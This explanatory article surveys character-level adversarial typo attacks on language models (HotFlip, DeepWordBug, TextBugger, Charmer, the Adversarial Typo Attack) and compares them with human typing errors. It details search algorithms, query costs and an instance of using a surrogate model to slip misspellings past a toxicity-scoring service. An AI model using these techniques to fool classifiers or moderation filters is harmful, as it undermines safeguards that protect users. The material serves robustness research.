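# Adversarial typos and human typing errors: how natural are the character changes that break language models?

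## What is an adversarial typo, and what would make one natural?

An adversarial typo is a small change to the characters of a text, chosen because it makes a particular language model fail. Researchers have built such typos since 2017, first against text classifiers and translation programs and more recently against large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots. Many of these typos look like everyday misspellings, but how well they test a model's handling of ordinary writing depends on how closely they resemble the errors people make.

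*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that sorts news items into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. One item reported that the South African township of Soweto was marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier filed it under World with 57% confidence. When the researchers changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier filed it under Science/Technology with 95% confidence. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to tell positive from negative reviews. In a sentence about a subject that "should inspire reaction in its audience", the program changed "inspire" to "inspird". BERT takes in text as word pieces, so it receives "inspird" as *ins*, *pi* and *rd*.

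Each case involves a single character, but "inspird" is an easy slip because the D key touches the E key on an English keyboard. It is hard to see how someone would type "mooP" by accident, since the P key is on the other side of the keyboard from D and a capital also needs the shift key.

### Four edits and a distance

Character attacks use four edits: replacing a character, inserting one, deleting one and swapping two neighbouring characters. HotFlip uses the first three. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) added the swap. The examples below come from HotFlip, Adv-BERT and *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017), which tested translation systems.

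| Edit | Example | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | noise → noide | 1 |
| Insert | past → pas!t | 1 |
| Delete | school → schol | 1 |
| Swap neighbours | noise → nosie | 2 |

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits, because turning "noise" into "nosie" means replacing *i* with *s* and then *s* with *i*. A common variant, the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, counts such a swap as one edit. An attack limited to "one edit" can therefore include swaps only if the researcher uses Damerau–Levenshtein distance.

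Even a limit of one edit per word allows many different typos. Using only lower-case letters, "noise" has 125 possible replacements, 151 insertions, 5 deletions and 4 swaps, for a total of 285 different strings. If each word in a ten-word sentence can change independently and has about as many options, the sentence has more than 10²⁴ versions. That is too many to try, so attackers need search algorithms.

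Edit distance is easy to compute and cap, but it measures only the size of a change, not how natural it looks. Both "mooP" and "inspird" are one edit from the original word, but "inspird" looks more like a human typo. "Funnnn" is three insertions away from "fun", yet few readers would suspect that a machine wrote it.

### What reaches the model

Before most language models process text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into units from a fixed vocabulary, as *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) describes. The model receives these units rather than letters. This is called subword tokenisation because many of the units are smaller than words. Common words often have their own unit, and the tokeniser splits rarer words into parts. BERT's tokeniser, for example, splits "robustness" into *robust* and *ness*.

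A typo can completely change the units a word is split into. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives the example of "development", which is a single unit when spelled correctly. With a stray *f*, "develfopment" is split into *dev*, *elf*, *op* and *ment*. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one unit, but "youneg" becomes *you* and *neg*. These words have barely changed to a human reader, but the model has to recover the intended word from units that may have little to do with it.

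Not every typo does this. "Robustnesss", with an extra *s* at the end, keeps the pieces *robust* and *ness* and gains a third, so two typos at the same edit distance can change the model's input by very different amounts. Typos can also disrupt models that read characters directly. The news classifier in HotFlip used each word's letters to compute a vector, a list of numbers, and one edit could move that vector a long way. After Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", its closest neighbours included "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the nearest five.

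### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, such as HotFlip, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which are derivatives used here to estimate how much each possible character change would increase the model's error. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit texts and look at the outputs.

Belinkov and Bisk used a fixed rule to swap letters or replace them with those on neighbouring keys, without using the model to choose the changes. Papers often classify such noise as a black-box attack, but "random typo" describes it better, since nobody selected the typo for its effect.

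The distinction between the two kinds of access is also less strict than it sounds. In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched for harmful typos on open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and then tested closed models on the same misspelled questions.

### Average case and worst case

Random and adversarial typos go with two different measures of accuracy. Let *f* be the model, *x* a text and *y* its correct answer. Let *q* be a rule that draws a misspelled version x̃ of the text at random, and let *B(x)* be the set of all misspelled versions that the test allows. Average-case accuracy is

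$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not, and the symbol 𝔼 stands for a mean. In words: draw a text, draw a typo for it, and record how often the model is still right. Worst-case accuracy, which Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, call robust accuracy, puts a minimum in place of the second mean:

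$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{worst}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)}\;\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]$$

Now a text counts only if the model is right on every allowed version of it.

Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a test allows the 285 misspellings of "noise" in some sentence, and the model answers correctly for all but one. If *q* draws each misspelling with equal probability, average-case accuracy on that sentence is 99.6%, while worst-case accuracy is zero. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) describes the average-case measure as the probability that the answer stays the same under random noise, and the worst-case measure as only whether that probability is less than one.

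*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) offers a middle ground, counting an input as safe if the share of harmful changes stays below a chosen tolerance. Its experiments concern images, but by the same definition, the "noise" sentence would count as safe with a tolerance of 1%.

Worst-case accuracy is also hard to measure, because a search for a harmful typo may miss one that exists. Jones and colleagues therefore point out that accuracy under a search-based attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

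The right measure depends on who is typing. Someone trying to get past a filter needs only one failure and can search for it, so the minimum matters. For a user who mistypes a question by accident, the mean matters, provided that *q* resembles the way people type. A program that picks letters with equal chance will write "noqse" as often as "noide", so its mean doesn't reflect the typos people actually make.

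### Three meanings of "natural"

Papers on this subject often describe their typos as natural or realistic. They do not all mean the same thing.

One meaning of "natural" is how likely people are to make that exact typo, such as typing "inspird" when they intend to write "inspire". Researchers usually approach this indirectly. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) ties its typos to the slips people ordinarily make on a QWERTY keyboard. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) compares its five types of typo with a corpus of 729,755 annotated errors from Korean keyboard and voice input. That comparison is a better check than intuition, but it tests types of typo rather than individual ones. Swapping two letters may be a common kind of error even if a particular swap in a particular word almost never happens.

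Perceived naturalness depends on what readers believe. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, define naturalness as the perception that a human produced the text. In the study for *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), people marked the typos in sentences as natural or unnatural. These judgments vary with the setting. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, observe that a sentence that raises no suspicion in a kindergartner's homework may raise a lot in an academic paper.

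Dyrmishi and colleagues treat meaning preservation, which they call validity, as separate from naturalness. They test whether readers give the altered text the same label as the original, such as "positive review". This standard is usually looser than recovering the sentence's meaning, and much looser than recovering each word, since a reader can stumble over one word of a review and still see that the reviewer hated the film. Occasionally, keeping the label is the stricter standard. Morris and colleagues imagine a task of telling Modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

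A typo can pass one of these tests and fail another:

- "MooP" preserves meaning, since the phrase "of optimism" leads the reader straight back to "mood". It fails on likelihood.
- "Dub" for "dumb" does well on likelihood, because dropping a letter is an ordinary slip. It fails on meaning, because the result is a different word.
- "DemocRATs" passes on perceived naturalness, since any reader will see a person's hostility in it. As an accident of typing it is close to impossible.

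The last two examples come from *Perturbations in the Wild* by Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), who collected misspellings from online text and had people compare them with the output of an attack program called TextBugger. The O key touches the L key, so "faioure" is a plausible slip for "failure", but the annotators found "faiilure" more human because it was easier to understand. Studies of which typos readers expect therefore can't replace studies of which typos people make, or the reverse.

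An edit that produces a real word can change what the correct output is. Changing one letter of the German "nacht" (night) gives "nackt" (naked), and Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou note that a translation system that then writes "nude" has not made a mistake. They therefore barred any edit that produced a word already in the vocabulary, as the HotFlip researchers had done. This rule makes attacks fairer, but it also excludes a kind of typo that people do make.

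### Human error and deliberate respelling

Counting every misspelling written by a person as a natural typo would still be too broad, because people also misspell on purpose. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) treat "certianly" and "shpuld" as probable accidents, and "l8" for "late" and "funnnn" for "fun" as probably deliberate. They also warn that nobody can establish a writer's intention from the text alone. For example, "funnnn" might come from a key held down too long.

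Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, report that linguists reserve "error" for misspellings caused by a lack of knowledge and "mistake" for those caused by fatigue or carelessness. For adversarial typos, both count as human error because the writer intended neither. A deliberate respelling is different because the writer chose it, perhaps for emphasis, as a joke, or to get a banned word past a moderation system.

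Le and colleagues took their misspellings from more than 18 million sentences in datasets they chose because they contained offensive material, such as hate speech. Humans produced those misspellings, but people who write such comments often have a reason to disguise their words, so the collection provides little evidence about the errors people make when typing in a hurry.

Belinkov and Bisk collected errors from sources such as Wikipedia revisions and language learners' essays and called them natural noise, but they inserted those errors into clean transcripts of talks wherever a matching word occurred. Sperduti and Moreo prefer the term "hybrid" for this, since the misspellings are real but the experimenter chooses where they appear.

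### How the question arose

Belinkov and Bisk published their translation test in November 2017, and HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, followed in December. Both papers called their altered texts adversarial examples, a term already established in image recognition for inputs designed to make a model fail, but they used it for very different things. Belinkov and Bisk altered every word they could and wanted, among other things, to encourage more linguistically accurate artificial noise. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted the most damage from the fewest changes, and said they would use gradients instead of changing text at random.

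In 2018 Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou applied both approaches to translation, using random edits and gradient-guided edits, and described white-box attacks as an approximation of the worst case. The typos themselves still differed. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues, lists HotFlip among the attacks that permit any replacement character and Belinkov and Bisk's test among those that imitate human mistakes.

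Adv-BERT belongs partly to each group. Sun and colleagues used gradients to find the word that mattered most to the model, then changed it only in ways that could happen when typing on a keyboard, such as turning "inspire" into "inspird".

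## How does an attack find the typo that breaks a model?

Trying every typo is slow even for one short sentence. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper limit on how many there are. A text of *L* characters has 2*L* + 1 places for an edit: the characters, the gaps between them and the two ends. At each place the attacker can put any of the *A* characters in the alphabet, or nothing, so there are at most (*A* + 1)(2*L* + 1) versions with one edit. This is a slight overcount because some edits produce the same text. For example, deleting either *l* from "Hello" gives "Helo".

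In SST-2, a standard collection of movie-review sentences, the average sentence has about 214 such places, and the alphabet has 55 characters, including punctuation. That allows nearly 12,000 versions with one edit and more than 140 million with two. Testing each version takes one model call (one run of the model on one text). Attack algorithms differ in how they avoid most of these calls and in which edits they forbid. Those restrictions largely determine whether the resulting typos could pass for human ones.

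### HotFlip: one gradient for every flip

HotFlip works on models that read text character by character. Such a model receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for that character. If the alphabet is just *a*, *b* and *c*, then *a* is (1, 0, 0) and *b* is (0, 1, 0). Ebrahimi and colleagues call replacing one character with another a flip. Flipping *a* to *b* means adding (−1, 1, 0) to the vector for *a*. For a whole text, the flip is a long vector *v* that is zero except for −1 in the old character's slot and 1 in the new character's slot.

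The attacker wants the flip that most increases the loss *J*, a number that grows as the model gives the correct answer less probability. The exact method is to make each flip in turn and run the model again. HotFlip instead computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vectors. This takes one forward pass, which is an ordinary run of the model, and one backward pass, which works back from the loss to the input. The gradient has an entry for every character of the alphabet at every position, including all the characters that are not there. Multiplying it by *v* picks out two of these entries:

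$$J(x+v,y)-J(x,y)\;\approx\;\nabla_x J(x,y)^{\top}v\;=\;\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

Here *x* is the text, *y* is its correct answer, and the flip changes the character at position *i* from *a* to *b*. The estimated change in loss is the gradient for the new character minus the gradient for the old one. Computing the gradient once therefore gives an estimate for every possible flip in the text.

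Suppose the text is "ca" and the gradients are as follows. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Position | Current character | Gradient for *a* | Gradient for *b* | Gradient for *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c* | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | *a* | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Four flips are possible:

- *c* to *a* at position 1: 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2
- *c* to *b* at position 1: 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5
- *a* to *b* at position 2: 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8
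- *a* to *c* at position 2: 0.1 − (−0.5) = 0.6

HotFlip would change *a* to *b* at position 2, which gives "cb". The largest gradient in the table is 0.9, for *b* at position 1, but the *c* already there has a gradient of 0.4, so that swap would gain less.

If one flip is not enough, the attacker has to compute new gradients, because the first edit changes the effect of the others. A greedy search would continue only from the best candidate, "cb" at 0.8. A beam search keeps several of the best candidates at each step, so with a beam of two it would also keep "cc" at 0.6. Suppose that, according to the new gradients, a second flip would add at most 0.1 to "cb", but changing the first letter of "cc" to *b* would add 0.7. The totals are 0.9 and 1.3, so the beam search ends with "bc", which the greedy search would have missed.

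For *r* edits and a beam of width *b*, the search needs on the order of *br* forward passes and as many backward passes. Computing the exact loss for every flip would take on the order of *brLA* calls to the model. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam width of ten.

The researchers treat insertions and deletions as chains of flips. Inserting a letter pushes every later letter in the word one place to the right, and each of those shifts counts as a flip. Because longer chains have longer vectors, they divide the summed estimate by the vector's length. In their experiments, about 80% of the changes selected were plain flips, and deletions were selected twice as often as insertions.

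HotFlip places few limits on its edits. It can change at most 10% of a text's characters, and the altered word must not already be in the vocabulary. Otherwise it can put any character anywhere, for example turning "you" into "yoTu" or "Alps" into "llps". The vocabulary rule doesn't seem to exclude every real word, since one printed example changes "ships" to "hips".

### How good does the estimate have to be?

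A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a flip replaces a whole character, so estimates based on the gradient can be wrong. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested these estimates in their 2018 translation study. In every word of their German test sentences, they made the flip with the highest estimated increase in loss. They then added up the estimates for each sentence and compared the totals with the true increases. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was 0.61, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The estimates also varied less than the true increases, so they were poor predictors of how much the loss would rise.

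The search uses the estimates only to choose which edit to make, so their scale doesn't matter if their order is right. The attacker then runs the model on the edited text to check whether the attack worked. A bad estimate can therefore waste an edit, but it won't lead the attacker to mistake a failed attack for a successful one.

The correlation of 0.61 may still slightly overstate how well the method works. It comes from comparing whole sentences with a flip in every word, and longer sentences add more terms to both totals, which could raise the correlation. An attacker has the harder task of ranking different flips within the same sentence.

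The translation study also improved the beam search. After two edits, the search has already run the model on the edited text and computed the true loss. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore ranked candidates by that loss plus the estimate for the next edit, instead of adding up estimates from the start.

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, went further with a version called HotFlip+. It uses gradients to draw up a shortlist of flips, then runs the model on each one to find its real effect. They attacked a classifier that detects toxic comments and counted the flips needed to change its answer:

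| Search | Average flips, all comments | Average flips, without repeated profanities |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, beam of 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 |

The right-hand column leaves out the roughly 15% of comments that consist mostly of repeated profanities and need many flips. For the other comments, a wider beam made almost no difference. HotFlip+, which checks the real effects, needed about half a flip fewer per comment but took nearly three times as long as HotFlip with a beam of ten. For most texts, the rough estimate was good enough to find a harmful typo within two or three edits.

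An attacker can also aim for a particular mistake by changing the loss. In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for edits that made a chosen English word more probable. Replacing the German "Psychotherapeut" with "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed the system's translation from "therapist" to "psychopath". These attacks could change up to 20% of the characters, and the altered word does not look like an accidental typo.

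### Finding the important words without gradients

HotFlip needs the model's parameters, which owners of commercial systems rarely publish. An attacker can use a substitute model instead. Gil and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate HotFlip's choices on their own toxicity classifier, then used it to alter comments they sent to Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service. The network picks a position and a new character in about 12 milliseconds, without querying the target.

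Other black-box attacks query the target model directly. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which scores how much each word matters, then misspells the highest-scoring words. The attacker has to see the model's confidence in its answer, because changing one word would rarely change the label itself.

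Gao and colleagues tried four ways of scoring a word. Take "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant":

- The replace-1 score is the drop in confidence when a marker for an unknown word takes the place of "favorite".
- The temporal head score compares "This is definitely my favorite" with "This is definitely my".
- The temporal tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant".
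- The combined score adds the head score to a weighted tail score.

DeepWordBug then swaps two neighbouring letters, deletes a letter, inserts a random letter or replaces a letter with a random one. It makes no model calls to decide which letter to use. The choice of letter hardly mattered for one of the two models Gao and colleagues attacked, because that model read whole words from a fixed dictionary. Every word outside the dictionary, whether "Computnr" or "Compter", became the same "unknown" token. A random edit was also unlikely to produce another dictionary word, since there are about eight billion seven-letter strings and a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 entries. When the researchers compared the four edits on a news classifier, they worked about equally well, except that swaps did worse because each one used up two units of edit distance.

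DeepWordBug limits only the total edit distance, and Gao and colleagues mostly set that limit at 30. It can change a word's first and last letters, and a replacement letter can come from anywhere on the keyboard, as in "Texm" for "Team". The news items in their test averaged about 41 words, and each replacement altered a different word, so 30 edits could misspell nearly three-quarters of an average item. In emails averaging 190 words, 30 edits could misspell 16% of the words. The published procedure keeps editing until it reaches the limit, even if the model has already failed.

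Longer texts take more calls because each word needs a score. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) reports about 60 calls per attack on BERT for texts averaging 39 words, and about 200 for texts averaging 230 words.

Later researchers often run these attacks from a software library, whose versions can differ from the originals. *TextAttack* (2020) describes one such library, in which DeepWordBug keeps the maximum edit distance of 30 but cannot change the same word twice or alter stopwords (very common words such as "the"). The library's HotFlip replaces whole words, at most two per text, so a result labelled "HotFlip" may involve no typos.

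### TextBugger: testing several misspellings

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) also starts with the important words, but it chooses how to misspell them based on the model's response. For a long text, its black-box attack first submits each sentence separately. It discards the sentences that the model labels differently from the whole text and begins with the one labelled most confidently. It then deletes each word in that sentence in turn and records how far the model's confidence falls. When gradients are available, the attack uses them to rank the words instead.

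For each important word, TextBugger creates five candidates, which Li and colleagues call bugs, and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most:

- a space inside the word, as in "awf ul"
- a missing letter, as in "folish"
- two swapped neighbours, as in "fooilsh"
- a look-alike character, as in "fo0lish" with a zero, or a letter from a neighbouring key
- a different word with a similar meaning, such as "silly" for "foolish"

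Deletions and swaps don't change a word's first or last letter, and swaps apply only to words of more than four letters. Li and colleagues say they insert spaces only into words of fewer than six characters, although their examples include "f oolish", which has seven letters. The attack also stops if a program that compares sentence meanings scores the altered text's similarity to the original at 0.8 or less, where identical texts score 1.

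These rules do more to keep the text readable than to imitate typing errors. People often drop or swap letters by accident, but they usually write a zero for an *o* on purpose, and "silly" is a synonym, not a misspelling. Since TextBugger picks whichever candidate works best, its overall success rate combines accidental-looking typos with deliberate look-alike spellings and synonyms.

Li and colleagues argue that choosing among candidate misspellings lets their attack alter fewer words than DeepWordBug, which picks its misspelling at random. The choice matters more for a model such as BERT than for one with a fixed dictionary, because BERT splits different misspellings of a word into different pieces.

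### Trying every edit under narrow rules

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, wanted to test a defence against the worst typo available. To find it, they permitted few enough edits that they could try them all, rather than use a shortcut that might miss it.

The attack by Pruthi and colleagues can swap two neighbouring letters, drop or add a letter, or replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key. It changes only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and it skips stopwords. They based these rules on studies in which people could still read words with jumbled inner letters as long as the first and last letters stayed in place.

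To attack with one edit, the program tries each permitted edit until one changes the model's answer. This search finds a harmful typo whenever the rules allow one, so the model's accuracy under the attack is its exact worst-case accuracy for one edit.

Trying every combination of *m* edits on a text of length *l* takes work proportional to *l* to the power *m*, so testing every pair takes far longer than testing every single edit. Pruthi and colleagues instead keep the single edit that leaves the model least confident, then try all the permitted edits on the remaining words. This keeps the work proportional to *l*, but it can miss a harmful pair of edits that do little damage separately. Their accuracy figures for two edits are therefore upper bounds on the model's accuracy under the worst pair.

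Pruthi and colleagues' rules are meant to keep words readable, not to reproduce likely typing errors. They limit where a word can be changed but allow any letter to be added. Of the 285 misspellings of "noise", they permit about 120, and 101 of those are insertions. The attack may therefore write "noqise", an unlikely slip. It may not write "moise", even though M is next to N on the keyboard, because that changes the first letter.

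Being able to add any letter also helps the attack. Pruthi and colleagues found that added letters did the most damage and swaps the least. They attribute this to the number of different inputs each type of edit can produce, and they use the same reasoning to explain why models that read characters or word pieces were more vulnerable than models with a fixed dictionary.

### Charmer: probing positions first

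Abad Rocamora and colleagues took almost the opposite approach with an attack called Charmer, which permits nearly every edit and relies on a search that needs less computation. They argue that whole-word scores can be a poor guide to which characters matter, so they score positions instead.

Charmer first tests each of the 2*L* + 1 places in a text of *L* characters, counting both the characters and the gaps around them. It puts a space at each place in turn, or deletes the character if it is already a space, and records the loss. The loss is the model's score for the highest-scoring wrong answer minus its score for the right one, so the model has failed once the loss passes zero. Charmer keeps the 20 places with the highest loss, tries every character in the alphabet and a deletion at each, and makes the single edit that gives the highest loss. If the model still answers correctly, Charmer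 repeats the process on the edited text.

DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank their words once, but Charmer ranks its positions again after each edit because one edit can change which other positions matter. It keeps the top 20 positions because, in tests of values from 1 to 70 on SST-2, keeping more than 20 added running time but few extra successes. A faster version, Charmer-Fast, keeps only the top position.

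For an average SST-2 sentence of about 106 characters, choosing the first edit takes roughly this many model calls:

| Method | Model calls for the first edit |
|---|---|
| Trying all one-edit versions | Up to about 12,000 |
| HotFlip | One forward and one backward pass |
| DeepWordBug | One per word, so around 20 |
| TextBugger | One per sentence, one per word and five for the chosen word |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Up to one per permitted edit, or about 120 for a five-letter word |
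| Charmer | 214 + 20 × 56 = 1,334 |
| Charmer-Fast | 214 + 56 = 270 |

Charmer needs far more model calls than DeepWordBug, but far fewer than an exhaustive search. Each call to a large language model takes a lot of compute, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues use Charmer-Fast on these models and add another shortcut. They hide each token in turn to find the most important ones, then test only the positions inside those tokens.

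Charmer can make at most 10 edits, or 20 for the longer news items, and can use only characters that occur in the dataset. It can change the first letter of a word, split a word in two or edit the same word several times. Abad Rocamora and colleagues defend this freedom by arguing that an attacker can ruin one word if the sentence keeps its meaning. That is reasonable for someone trying to fool a classifier, but it has no bearing on how people mistype. Charmer's most common edits were insertions of punctuation, such as brackets, question marks and dollar signs.

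### The Adversarial Typo Attack: typing mistakes for chat models

HotFlip's shortcut doesn't work on most current language models because they receive tokens, so the gradient has no entries for individual letters. In their Adversarial Typo Attack, Gan and colleagues use the gradient only to find influential words, and find the misspellings by trial and error.

They also needed a new definition of success. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, while a chat model can reply to a maths problem with any text. Gan and colleagues gave every question the same target reply, *T*: "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." Their search looks for the misspelled question *Q*′ that minimises

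$$\mathcal{L}(T\mid Q')=-\log p(T\mid Q')$$

The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely. This attack lowers the loss on an unhelpful answer, much as the translation attack made "psychopath" more probable, whereas HotFlip raises the loss on the correct answer.

Gan and colleagues measure how many questions the model gets wrong, but their search looks for typos that make a refusal more likely, because a refusal is a suitable target for any question. The model doesn't need to refuse for the attack to work. However, the typo that most encourages a refusal may not be the one most likely to cause a wrong answer, so the search may miss more harmful typos.

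Each round of the search makes one edit:

1. Compute the gradient and select the *k* words with the greatest influence on the loss.
2. Pick one of those words at random, then a random letter in it, then a random mistake from a list of typing errors for that letter. Repeat this to produce a batch of *B* misspelled questions.
3. Run the model on all *B* questions and keep the one with the lowest loss.

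Each round therefore requires one gradient computation and *B* more model calls, regardless of the question's length. Gan and colleagues ran the search for one, two, four and eight rounds.

The list contains four types of error: hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, leaving a letter out and adding a space. In a question about beef jerky, for example, the attack changed "beef" to "beec", replacing F with the neighbouring C. Gan and colleagues left out random capitals and digits in place of letters, as in "mooP" and "fo0lish", because users would usually notice and correct them.

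The attack has no rule against changing a word's first or last letter, or against producing another real word. In a multiple-choice question about objectives, it changed the option "Time-bound" to "Tie-bound". A person could easily make that typo, but it changes the option's meaning.

Whitespace errors are a less convincing case. Gan and colleagues describe them as pressing the space bar too often between words, yet some of their examples have a space inside a word, such as "jer kg" for "jerky". These errors were the most common edit in their collection of adversarial questions.

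Even with a realistic list, the attack draws from the possible errors for a letter with equal probability, so a mistake people rarely make is as likely to enter the batch as a common one. It then keeps whichever candidate makes the refusal most likely.

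## Do adversarial typos resemble the errors people make?

Character attacks make the same basic changes that people make. Damerau's *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (1964) described a program that assumed each unknown word had one wrong, missing or extra letter, or one swapped pair. Attacks today use the same four edits, but they resemble human errors much less in which letters they introduce and which words they change.

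### How many edits, and of what kind?

Most misspelled words contain a single error. *Automatically Correcting Words in Text* (Kukich, 1992), a survey of spelling correction, puts the share at roughly 80%, but it varies with the type of writing. The share was 94% among 50,000 misspellings in databases of scientific text and 69% in high-school students' handwritten essays. According to *Spellcheckers*, the single-error pattern fits mistyped words better than words the writer cannot spell.

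An attack limited to one edit per word is therefore realistic in this respect. Attacks with a budget for the whole text can make several edits to one word, as the targeted translation attacks did. "Psy6hothearpeiut", which Ebrahimi and colleagues put in place of "Psychotherapeut", combines three edits: a 6 replaces the *c*, the *r* and *a* are swapped, and an extra *i* appears before the *u*. The swap would pass as a slip, and so would the extra *i*, since I is next to U on the keyboard, but the 6 is far from C.

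Attacks with harder goals produced stranger strings. One search changed the German "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt" to make the system translate it as "throwaway", which it had ranked only as the hundredth most likely word, instead of "competition". Successful attacks that aimed only to remove a word from the translation needed fewer than two edits on average. One of these changed the name "Auguste" to "Afuiguste".

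The kinds of edit also vary among both people and attacks. Grudin (1983), in *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing*, recorded six professional typists copying magazine articles at speed and compared them with high-school beginners. The table compares their errors with HotFlip's edits and the misspellings in *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery*. HotFlip's insertion and deletion figures are calculated from the proportions that Ebrahimi and colleagues reported. Rows may not add up to 100% because some errors fit none of the four types.

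| Errors | Replace | Insert | Delete | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners (Grudin) | 75% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| Six professionals, lowest to highest (Grudin) | 4–69% | 17–75% | 5–21% | 3–11% |
| Misspellings in *A Robust Text Processing Technique* | 19% | 27% | 34% | 12.5% |
| HotFlip | about 80% | about 7% | about 13% | not used |

Replacements make up a much larger share of HotFlip's edits than of the misspellings in the third row, but the share is close to that of beginners learning to type. One professional made mostly insertions and another mostly replacements. *Correcting the Autocorrect* (2020) drew on 39,171 misspellings from Twitter and found mostly replacements, insertions and deletions, with few swaps. Because people vary so much, the mix of edits is weak evidence of whether a set of typos is human.

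In their translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues checked how many human errors the four edits can reproduce, using real misspellings that Belinkov and Bisk had collected. A single flip, insertion, deletion or swap accounted for 64% of the Czech errors, 80% of the German and 70% of the French. Single swaps were the least common of the four in every language.

The remaining errors differ from the correct word by more than one edit. The German examples that Belinkov and Bisk print include "Agromelationen" for "Agglomerationen", which combines missing letters with a swap, and "wonnen" for "wohnt", where the writer got the verb form wrong. The Czech errors come from essays by non-native speakers, who also chose wrong inflections and colloquial forms. Most of the French errors, which come from Wikipedia edits, involve a wrong accent, homophone or conjugation.

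These percentages show only that the edits can produce most human errors. The edits can also produce a vast number of strings that no one writes, because they can put almost any letter almost anywhere.

### Which letter, and where in the word?

When people hit a wrong key, it is usually close to the right one. In Grudin's data, adjacent keys in the same row accounted for 59% of beginners' replacements and 31% of professionals', and the nearest keys in the same column accounted for another 8% and 16%. In a 1928 collection of 60,000 errors, the figures were 43% for the same row and 15% for the same column. Errors become much less common as the distance grows. In the 1928 data, the median count was 974 for neighbouring keys under two fingers of the same hand, 149 for keys two apart and 60 for keys three apart.

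People also hit keys far from the one they intended, so a distant replacement doesn't prove that a typo was machine-made. Typists sometimes use the correct finger of the wrong hand, typing D for K, and this accounted for 10% of the errors in the 1928 collection. *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* (2023) found so many distant-key replacements in typos from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that it rejected the assumption that errors stay near the intended key. In the search queries studied in *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021), both the keyboard and pronunciation influenced the errors.

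HotFlip's search uses no information about the keyboard. Ebrahimi and colleagues print ten character edits, five of which are replacements: "mooP" for "mood", "oBposition" for "opposition", "llps" for "Alps", "taln" for "talk" and "loral" for "local". None uses a neighbouring key, whereas about three of the five would have if they had followed the pattern of Grudin's beginners. The two insertions are an exclamation mark in "pas!t" and a capital T in "yoTu". Ten examples chosen for print are a small sample, but nothing in the method would favour neighbouring keys in a larger one.

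HotFlip's capitals are harder to explain as slips. People do capitalise by accident. One of Grudin's typists wrote "Even Experts" for "Even experts", probably because the first word had just required a space, a shift and an *e*. But that capital is at the start of a word, where capitals normally go. HotFlip puts them in the middle or at the end because the model treats "p" and "P" as different characters, and the search picks whichever raises the loss more.

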